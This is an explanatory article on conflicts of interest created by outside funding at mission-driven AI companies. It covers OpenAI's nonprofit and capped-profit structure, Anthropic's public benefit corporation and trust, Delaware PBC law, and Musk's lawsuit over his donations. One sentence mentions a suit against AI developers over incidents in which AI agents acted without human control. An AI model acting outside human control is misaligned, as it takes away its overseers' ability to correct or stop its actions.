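# Conflicts of interest from outside funding in mission-driven AI companies, and the safeguards against them

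## What a conflict of interest is, and how outside money creates one

Several of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a public purpose, or mission, written into their founding documents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a charity. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a business whose charter names a benefit to humanity. Both have needed far more money than donors could give, and they have taken it from investors, computing suppliers, governments and wealthy individuals. These funders want things outside the mission, most obviously a return on their money. Directors and executives therefore have a duty to the mission while depending on funders who want something else, and many of them own shares as well. This is a conflict of interest, and the two companies have tried an unusually wide range of legal devices to contain it.

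### The definition

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics, where doctors and researchers often take money from drug companies. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave it its modern form in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes a version that defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A US Institute of Medicine committee adopted this account in 2009, but the chapter of its report titled *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies) requires only that the circumstances create "a risk" of undue influence. The earlier wording might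 suggest that undue influence is the normal outcome, whereas the committee's wording also covers cases where it may never occur.

The primary interest is what a person's role obliges them to serve. For a charity's director, it is the charity's purpose. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and the committee regarded most of them as legitimate within limits. They become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, not because it corrupts more.

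A conflict of interest is a feature of a person's situation and exists whether or not they give way to it, so saying "I would never let money affect my decision" does not show that they have none. The committee left motives out because outsiders can seldom discover them, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. It also rejected the proposal to judge the decisions instead, because many of the people affected by a decision cannot assess it, experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done, and many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. The choice between releasing a new AI model and holding it back for more testing is often a close call.

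Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee measured severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the harm that could follow. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the decision-maker's discretion. Seriousness depends on the value of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and how accountable the decision-maker is. A frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable systems of its day, ranks high by most of these measures. According to the Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic itself has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people.

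### Bias, corruption and dependence

Bias is an actual distortion of judgment. Bias and conflicts of interest can each occur without the other. The committee held that once a secondary interest distorts a professional's decision, the matter is no longer mainly a conflict of interest. It may be malpractice, scientific misconduct or the taking of kickbacks, each of which calls for different procedures.

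Corruption is harder to distinguish from a conflict of interest. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, Thompson (2018) separated individual from institutional corruption. In individual corruption, of which bribery is the standard case, an official does a favour in exchange for personal gain, and the official's motive links the two. In institutional corruption, the gain is something the institution legitimately needs, the giver receives access more than any particular favour, and the link is the arrangement's tendency to subvert proper procedures, whatever anyone's motives. Thompson's leading example is the Keating Five, five US senators who improperly intervened with regulators for a savings-and-loan entrepreneur who had contributed to their campaigns. At least some of them did not seem to have corrupt motives, since raising money and helping constituents are both parts of a senator's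 job.

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose theory Thompson reviews, described a kind of corruption he called dependence corruption, in which an institution comes to depend on people other than those it should depend on. Lessig reads the US Constitution as requiring Congress to depend on the people alone, but its members also depend on the small minority who fund campaigns. The members may all be what Lessig calls "good souls" and still have this dependence. An AI company that cannot train its next model without a particular investor's money is in a similar position, even if no director would profit personally.

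Thompson objected that dependence is too simple an idea to cover every improper influence, since a lobbyist who contributes nothing to a politician's campaign may still get privileged access. This is a fair objection to dependence as a full theory of corruption, but dependence is still one particular risk. Whether a company's reliance on investors should be called corruption is more doubtful, because founders usually intend their company to have investors, but the reliance puts its judgment at risk either way. Dismissing a dishonest official can end a case of bribery, but an institution that needs money will still need it under honest successors, so reformers must find the money elsewhere or change the terms on which it comes.

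### Three examples

A director of an AI company who owns shares in a chip maker has a conflict of interest when the board chooses a chip supplier. The primary interest is a good deal for the company and its mission, and the secondary interest is the value of the director's own shares. The conflict exists even if the chip maker offers the best chips at the lowest price. The director can resolve it fairly easily by selling the shares or leaving the room while the others decide.

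A charity with one dominant donor is a harder case. No trustee gains personally, so the definition fits only if the charity's own need for income counts as a secondary interest. The Institute of Medicine committee did count it. The National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, another chapter of the 2009 report, extends the concept to risks that arise from an institution's own finances. Recusal doesn't help here, because every trustee has the same reason to please the donor, even if the donor obtained the money honestly.

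The committee's figures from medical societies show how hard it can be to give up outside money. The American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42 percent of its $80 million budget for 2006–07 to come from the drug industry. It calculated that refusing all industry money, including advertising, would raise each member's annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000. The Society for General Internal Medicine capped outside funding at 33 percent of its operating budget, with no more than 10 percent from health care companies together and 5 percent from any one of them. Such caps limit dependence directly, but they suit an organization that can fund itself mostly from members' fees.

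Staff whose savings are largely company shares gain personally when the share price rises. Suppose a researcher with such savings finds a fault in a model a week before its launch, and knows that a delay may lower the share price. She has a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense. The conflict is less severe because she has little discretion, but the executives who read her report also own shares. If everyone with a stake withdrew from the decision, nobody at the company would be left to make it.

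### OpenAI, Anthropic and the price of frontier AI

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Alnoor Ebrahim, who teaches management at Tufts University, found that its tax filing for 2022 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That comes close to a promise to have no conflict with investors. The filing for 2024 contains neither the word "safely" nor the clause about return. OpenAI had created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, with a cap on what investors could earn. In October 2025, after an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it recapitalised, replacing the capped interests with ordinary shares. The business is now OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit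 and the interests of people its conduct affects. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's directors and held 26 percent of the shares after the recapitalisation. Microsoft had 27 percent. Employees had about 25 percent, according to a governance overview by the blogger jeanne-s (2026).

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a PBC. Its certificate of incorporation, quoted in Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic never had a parent charity. It has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold a single special share that lets them elect directors. The share carries no economic rights, the Associated Press reported on Boston 25 News. The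 seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain other matters. Anthropic's investors include technology companies that also sell it computing. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Reuters had put its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion.

Training frontier models takes sums that charities seldom raise. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and by 2024 its total had passed $13 billion. According to Ebrahim, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the recapitalisation. By February 2026, OpenAI was discussing another $30 billion from SoftBank and up to $60 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft together. SoftBank's $41 billion equals about a sixth of the total revenues that the roughly 135,000 charities on California's register reported for 2017, which were about $237 billion according to the California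 Department of Justice's *Attorney General’s Guide for Charities*.

A charity cannot compete for billions of dollars by offering a return, because donors get no share of future profits. Investors can also attach conditions to their money. Under the terms of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024, the investment would turn into debt unless the company became a more conventional business with no cap on returns. That condition could influence the board's judgment even if no director owned shares.

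### What the law requires

A charity can make a surplus, but it cannot pay it out to anyone as profit. In California, its assets are irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purposes. If the directors close it down, whatever is left must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. (California calls its incorporated charities "public benefit corporations", but the Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that both OpenAI Group and Anthropic take, is a business.) A charity can own a business that has outside investors, as OpenAI did after 2019, but the charity's own directors cannot take a share of the earnings.

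Those directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the organisation and its purpose and not for themselves. California also requires at least 51 percent of the directors to be "disinterested", meaning that the charity pays neither them nor their family members for anything except service as a director. This rule applies only to payments from the charity, so the director with the chip shares would pass it. Separate approval rules cover deals between a charity and its insiders.

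Enforcement falls mainly to the California Attorney General, who has primary responsibility under Government Code section 12598 for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charitable assets. The office can recover excessive pay from directors and officers. Charities must also notify it or obtain its approval before certain transactions. The Attorney General's *Nonprofit Transactions Requiring Notice Or Attorney General Approval* lists these, including the sale of substantially all of a charity's assets and its conversion into a business. Because the OpenAI Foundation is headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware, California's rules on board composition serve here as an illustration. The attorneys general of both states oversee the foundation.

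Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter require PBC directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Investors' profit is a secondary interest for a charity's director, but it is one of the interests a PBC's director must serve. A PBC director's choice between profit and mission is therefore closer to what the Institute of Medicine committee called a conflict of obligation, a hard choice between two legitimate duties.

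A PBC director who personally owns shares has a private reason to favour the share price over the mission, which is a conflict of interest under the committee's definition. Delaware law is more lenient. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict when a director balances the two, unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation. Directors with large holdings can therefore count as disinterested in these decisions.

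Very few people can challenge the result. Section 365(b) rules out any duty to the mission's intended beneficiaries, so members of the public cannot sue over a PBC's neglect of humanity. Section 367 reserves suits over the balance for shareholders who hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares. For a company listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Now that Anthropic is listed, holders with $2 million of its stock can meet the threshold, whereas 2 percent of a $1.5 trillion company would be $30 billion. OpenAI Group, valued at over $500 billion in early 2026, has no listed shares, so plaintiffs there would need a stake worth more than $10 billion. The Foundation has a stake that large, but most of the other holders on that scale are investors with a financial reason not to enforce the mission.

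Shareholders who reach the threshold still have to win in court. In *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from May 2025, the litigator Tyler Whitmer noted that no shareholder had successfully sued to enforce a PBC's public benefit in any reported case, more than ten years after Delaware created the form. The first Delaware ruling on PBC directors' fiduciary duties, issued on 29 July 2026, was not such a case either.

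The company in that case, MPower Financing, lends to international students. It ran short of cash in early 2025 and turned to two investment funds that already held $108.9 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock. One of the funds had designated two of MPower's nine directors. The new financing let the funds convert debt into shares and end up with 85 percent of the company. Other shareholders sued. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), they challenged the search for a better price and said nothing in their complaint about MPower's public benefit.

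The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claim. Section 365(b) protects a balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs conceded that the committee of directors who approved the deal was disinterested. The court reasoned that, to show the decision was uninformed, they had to allege that the committee failed to consider all three interests it was required to balance, but they addressed only the shareholders' money. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) concluded that a public benefit corporation's board should have significant protection and flexibility if it is disinterested and informed and has a rational purpose.

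That protection also covers directors who put the mission first, which bears on a stronger claim made for the same podcast, that PBC directors, by default, cannot legally put the public interest ahead of profit. They may not ignore profit, but an informed and disinterested board that accepted lower returns to delay a dangerous product would have the same protection as one that released it. The court also held that PBC directors have no duty to sell the company for the highest price. The weakness of the form is that it allows directors to be loyal to the mission but gives outsiders no way to demand it, so outsiders have to use other laws. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, is a suit against OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers under a California business statute, over incidents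 in which AI agents acted without human control.

### The families of safeguard

Disclosure and recusal suit conflicts that belong to particular people. Where the whole organisation depends on a funder, a safeguard has to limit what the funder can gain or control, or give someone else the power to intervene. The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic combine six types:

- Disclosure: people with a competing interest reveal it, so that others can allow for it.
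- Recusal: a person with a personal interest in a decision steps out of it.
- Voteless shares: investors receive a claim on profits but no vote on who directs the company.
- Return caps: investors' total profit stops at a set multiple of what they put in.
- Control shares: a body with little or no claim on profits holds votes over the choice of directors.
- Outside enforcement: an attorney general, a court or another party that the company does not control can compel it to keep its commitments.

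## OpenAI's early donors and the lawsuit over their gifts

While OpenAI was only a charity, its outside money came as gifts, so there were no shareholder votes to limit and no investor returns to cap. When it announced its founding in December 2015, OpenAI said that donors had committed $1 billion. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave roughly $38 million, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy committed $30 million. If Open Philanthropy paid in full, these two donors supplied about half of the total. Each also had a place on the board for a time.

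### Open Philanthropy's grant and its disclosure

Open Philanthropy (2017) described its grant as general support of $10 million a year for three years. Under the same agreement, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for, among other things, more work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.

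The published grant page ended with a disclosure that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (Both Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.) The disclosure let readers discount the funder's praise of OpenAI's leaders.

However, disclosure could not correct any bias in the judgment behind the grant. Open Philanthropy had relied "in large part" on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable industry groups, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It did not say whether those two had advised on this choice or whether anyone had taken their jobs at OpenAI into account.

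Karnofsky's two jobs also conflicted. As a director he had a duty to OpenAI, while as head of the funder he would help judge whether OpenAI deserved more money. One question for renewal was whether the partnership was making OpenAI a better force for safety, so he would be helping to judge his own work there. Recusal is the usual remedy for a personal tie, but the purpose of the grant was to give Karnofsky a part in OpenAI's decisions.

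Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* requires staff who investigate a grant to report relevant relationships to the people who approve it. Unlike readers of a public disclosure, those people can act on the information. The safeguard is presumably weaker when the person with the relationship runs the organisation, since colleagues may hesitate to overrule their boss. In August 2017, five months after it published the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones, citing the privacy of staff and grantees.

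Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was more than a fifth of what OpenAI raised in gifts over five years, so the money very likely mattered to OpenAI. One critic, Hoffman (2017), argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the sum was too small to matter, OpenAI must have wanted a safety-minded funder's endorsement instead. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The endorsement was probably worth something to OpenAI as well.

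### Musk's gifts and the talks about control

Sam Altman, another founder and later OpenAI's chief executive, asked Musk in 2015 for $30 million over five years. According to trial evidence reported in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went the wrong way. Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. They never turned these messages into a written contract.

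Musk's cash reached OpenAI through intermediaries. Much of it passed through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and may advise on where the money goes, but the fund owns it. Other gifts went through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that accepts donations for a project that lacks its own tax exemption. Musk also paid the rent on OpenAI's office and gave four Tesla cars, which went to four employees he had named.

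By 2017 the founders agreed that donations would not be enough and discussed a for-profit arm. Musk was the largest backer and thought his equity should reflect it. According to Altman's account in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk insisted on complete control, said he wanted it only for the early days, and would not sign a contract with that limit. Altman said that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. Musk testified that he began losing confidence in Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, during the same negotiations.

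Musk stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million that year. He also tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, and resigned from the board in February 2018. He kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. Bloomberg Government compares the $38 million he gave with a $1 billion pledge that it attributes to him personally, but OpenAI's founding announcement attributed the pledge to its donors as a group.

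Whatever his motives, Musk, the largest donor, stopped giving while he was negotiating with the charity over who would own its business. This is the kind of dependence Lessig described, and OpenAI had it before it had any investors. A donor's power comes mainly from the prospect of the next payment, so once Musk had stopped giving and left the board, he had few ways to influence OpenAI besides a lawsuit.

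### The claims and the defence

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June, and filed in federal court in August. His AI company, xAI, became a co-plaintiff. They brought 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders, and the court dismissed many of them early. Three of Musk's claims went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026:

- Breach of charitable trust: Musk said he had given for a specific charitable purpose and that OpenAI had betrayed it.
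- Unjust enrichment: he said the defendants had profited unfairly from his gifts.
- Aiding and abetting: he said Microsoft had assisted the breach of trust by investing in OpenAI.

The first claim depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called that question a "toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in the meantime, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reported. At an earlier hearing she had said it was a lot of money to give "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025). Musk's lawyer answered that Musk and Altman had been very close. By January 2026 Musk was relying on two conditions he said he had attached to his gifts: that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*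 reports that the judge found the evidence unclear and left the claim for trial.

Musk sought up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he gave. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) complained that Musk now wanted remedies he had previously repudiated.

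OpenAI's main defense against the trust claim was that the money carried no restrictions. It argued that the donors were the funds and the fiscal sponsor, not Musk, because they owned the money when they passed it on. It also argued that the restrictions Musk's lawyers cited were only the public commitments in OpenAI's founding documents, which bind every gift to the charity and so placed no special restriction on his. OpenAI's audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and Musk, who had access to them, had not objected.

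OpenAI's argument against Musk is strong, but it is awkward for charities in general. It implies that a donor who relies on a charity's stated mission and asks for nothing further has no right to enforce that mission in court.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both his charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims. Following the verdict form's instructions, the jurors did not answer the remaining questions. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the trust claim.

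Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates were August 2021 for the trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The finding that he sued too late means that he knew, or with reasonable diligence should have known, that he could sue earlier, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman ends not with a bang, but a whimper* (2026) explains.

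The two sides had offered different timelines. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit company in 2019. It could also point to March 2019, when Altman sent Musk a draft press release about that company and Musk asked him to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

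The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. It also left open whether Microsoft had helped, and whether Musk's own attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business should count against him. Law360 overstated the verdict when it wrote that the jury "cleared" OpenAI of the alleged breach.

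Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, calling the verdict substantive and not technical. He had a point, because the jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when. But their finding that Musk sued too late doesn't settle whether his allegations were true.

The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She accepted the verdict at once, saying substantial evidence supported it, and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. Musk's lawyers promised an appeal, but a party must usually wait for judgment on the whole case, and antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May the lawyers asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims already tried, which a federal rule permits when there is no good reason for delay.

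Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case covering events up to August 2026, found that the judge had not entered such a judgment and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. An appeal that International Business Times reported that summer was in a different case, xAI's trade-secrets suit. If Musk appeals, he will have to challenge a finding of fact, which appeals courts seldom overturn.

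### Why a donor is a weak enforcer

The verdict was based on timing, but a donor who sues a charity must first have the right to sue. Under the traditional rule, which OpenAI traced in its motion to a 1964 California Supreme Court decision, someone who gives property outright to a charity keeps no legal interest in it and so cannot sue over its use. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, is more favorable to a person who creates a charitable trust. The judge relied on it when she let Musk's claim past its first test. OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted that part of the *Restatement*. The verdict did not settle this dispute, so the next donor to sue will face the same uncertainty.

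Musk also asked California's attorney general for permission to sue as a "relator", a private person who sues under the state's authority, but the attorney general refused.

A donor can strengthen its legal position with a contract. In a 2005 case discussed in OpenAI's motion, a donor's agreement with the UCLA Foundation provided that the gift would revert if the foundation broke the agreement's terms, and the court held that the donor could sue. Musk had no such clause and expressly disclaimed any right to get his money back. Open Philanthropy's grant was for general support, so unless its agreement contained a similar clause, Open Philanthropy would probably have had no stronger a case than Musk.

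Time limits on lawsuits make it harder for donors to sue when a charity changes gradually, as OpenAI did between 2019 and 2025. A donor who sues at the first change may have little harm to show, but waiting until the harm is clear may mean missing the deadline. A donor who has left the board also sees less of what the charity is doing, yet the time limit can run from when he should have known about the harm, even if he didn't.

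Most donors also have little reason to sue. Musk said the money he sought would go to the nonprofit, which is the proper remedy for a breach of charitable trust, but it means a donor who wins gets nothing back for years of legal costs. The donors most likely to sue are therefore those with a great deal of money or some other reason to sue, and Musk had both.

### A donor with a rival company

Musk launched xAI in 2023, the year before he first sued OpenAI. In 2025 he assembled a group of for-profit investors who offered $97 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The bid failed, and his AI business is now part of SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls. Judge Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a giant irony" and observed that Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field while warning of the dangers of OpenAI's structure.

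A donor who sues to enforce a charitable trust claims to represent the charity's purpose, so that purpose is the donor's primary interest in the case. Musk's secondary interest was xAI's position in the market. The remedies he sought would have served both interests, since removing OpenAI's leaders and breaking up its company might restore the nonprofit's control and would hold back a competitor. Savitt told reporters that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a rival, which may be true, but that motive would not make Musk's allegations false.

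Musk's other lawsuits make the commercial motive harder to discount. His company xAI accused OpenAI of inducing a former engineer to steal its trade secrets, and a San Francisco judge dismissed that claim in June 2026, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Another suit, in Texas, challenges the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices on antitrust grounds.

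Still, a rival has the money and the motive to pursue a case that ordinary donors would abandon. At trial, former directors testified about Altman's dismissal in 2023. The evidence also covered Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI and included a journal in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but that its worst documents on governance were now permanently public.

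The greater risk is that a donor with a competing business may settle such a case for his own benefit. On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to seek a settlement of the whole dispute, including the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. Musk could give up his appeal on the charitable trust in exchange for terms that help his own company. An attorney general would not have this conflict of interest, having no competing AI business.

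## OpenAI's capped-profit company and the dismissal of its chief executive

OpenAI had depended on gifts from a few large donors, and these gifts were far too small for its plans. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors and pay them part of its profits. OpenAI (2019) expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and said that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Most of OpenAI's staff now worked for the new company, which had around 100 employees.

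### The design of 2019

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the company while limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits. The original nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, and the investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025).

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. The paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. OpenAI later ran the business through a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, whose operating agreement warned investors more bluntly. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes its advice to view any investment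 "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. They were still legally investors and could earn a great deal.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, and OpenAI gave payouts to investors and employees as an example. This rule, which settled recusal in advance for a whole class of decisions, went further than California's rule on disinterested directors, which would ignore a share in a subsidiary's profits.

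The board had eight members in March 2019. Three were employees: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Another member was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation was one of the company's first investors. OpenAI did not say whether the foundation's stake counted as his. The stake could not make him richer, but he presumably wanted it to do well, so even then it was not entirely clear whom the rule covered.

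The rules left directors little room to favour investors openly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes a clause in the partnership agreement that gave the charity's purposes priority over "maximizing profits for the other participants". By December 2024 OpenAI was complaining that under these rules the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

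### The arithmetic of the cap

First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI negotiated each cap in advance with the investor concerned, and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds as the risk fell. An investor who puts in an amount I with a multiple m can therefore receive at most mI. If the company pays out a total of V over its life, the nonprofit receives what remains above all such claims:

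V − (m₁I₁ + m₂I₂ + m₃I₃ + …)

If V is smaller than the sum in brackets, nothing remains. (OpenAI capped employees' returns too, so their claims belong in the brackets as well.)

When OpenAI announced the cap, TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to generate $1 billion before the cap had any effect. According to The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI before ChatGPT*, an exhibit from the Musk trial shows that Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation invested $50 million each, the University of Michigan $20 million, a fund of the startup investor Y Combinator $10 million, and the trust of the programmer Paul Buchheit $3 million. If all five had the 100-fold cap, they could receive up to $13.3 billion on their combined $133 million before any returns above their caps went to the nonprofit.

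The company would have to be worth much more than $13.3 billion for this to happen, because these investors owned only part of it. If an investor pays $10 million for 1 percent of a company worth $1 billion, that stake reaches 100 times the investment when it is worth $1 billion and the whole company is worth $100 billion. If later fundraising shrinks the stake to half a percent, the company must be worth $200 billion. A cap of m times the investment starts to limit an investor's return once the company is worth m times what it was when the investor bought in, or more if new investors have diluted the stake.

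Until returns reach the cap, a capped investor gains from each extra dollar of profit as an ordinary shareholder does. A cap of 100 times the investment therefore affects who receives the profits if they are enormous, but gives investors almost no reason to be more patient with safety work while the company is growing. Musk had testified that OpenAI kept its promises as long as it capped investors' profits. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of this at trial, he replied, "It depends on how high the cap is."

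The legal scholar Gad Weiss raises two further doubts about caps in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. He argues that a technology company investing in an AI developer often wants early access to the technology, or a customer for its own services, and a cap on profits limits neither. He also expects capped investors to become more averse to financial risk. They have less to gain from the company's future value, so they may oppose spending now on safety that would pay off later. This second argument is weak when the cap is 100 times the investment, which leaves investors nearly all the upside, but stronger at the lower multiples that OpenAI gave later investors.

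### How the caps changed

The best-known cap, 100 times the original investment, applied to first-round investors but never to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which joined later. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps, but the figures stayed secret for years. The best evidence comes from the Musk case, where documents unsealed in January 2026 and testimony from the trial that spring provided most of them.

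Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers that gives a cap for each of Microsoft's three investments:

| Year | Amount invested | Cap | Most that Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | 6 times | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | | $92 billion |

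Musk's lawyers were not neutral, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same total from Microsoft's own planning documents of early 2023. Heath also gives a cap of $500 billion for Microsoft's first investment, but that figure comes from a conversation in November 2018, months before the deal, and contradicts the filing's account of the agreed terms.

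According to the same filing, Microsoft asked OpenAI to leave the 20-fold cap out of its public announcement. Microsoft's chief financial officer wrote in an internal email that the cap was "actually larger than 90% of public companies" and not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She was comparing the possible payout with the total value of those companies. Her reaction suggests that, even with the cap, Microsoft did not see its investment as anything like a donation.

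The multiples did fall, as OpenAI had predicted, but in 2023 it agreed to let Microsoft's cap rise again. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a Microsoft memo from January 2023, under which the $92 billion cap would rise with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Ignoring inflation and assuming no payments in the meantime, four such increases would take the cap to about $191 billion and ten to about $570 billion. The cap therefore grows like a debt with interest. Unless OpenAI's payouts exceed the increase each year, it will have more left to pay before the nonprofit receives its share above the cap.

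David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI had to make $275 billion to satisfy all the claims under the 2023 agreement. The nonprofit had a capped claim worth $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. It would therefore get about 2.2 percent of the first $275 billion, while Microsoft would get fifteen times as much. Schizer questioned whether Microsoft's contribution was worth fifteen times the nonprofit's. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who also testified as an expert, disputed that the nonprofit was treated unfairly in its dealings with Microsoft, according to Local News Matters.

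The 2.2 percent leaves out the nonprofit's right to everything above $275 billion. How generous this was depended on how far OpenAI would exceed that figure. Such a sum would have sounded fanciful in 2019, but by March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion. Caps that had once seemed too high to matter had become costly to the people whose returns they limited, which helps to explain why the investors of late 2024 wanted them removed.

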